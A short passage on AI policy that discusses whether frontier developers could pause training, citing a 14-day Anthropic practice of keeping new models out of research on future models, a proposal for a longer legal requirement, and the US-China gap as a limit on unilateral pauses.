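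Stopping training for months would require a rule for every leading developer, because a company that paused alone would fall behind, whether it agreed to the pause or was ordered to. In a modest experiment, Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require four to six times as long of everyone. He also estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An American rule could therefore probably hold for a few months, but a longer pause would need China's agreement, which neither a court order nor a threat from an American agency could secure.
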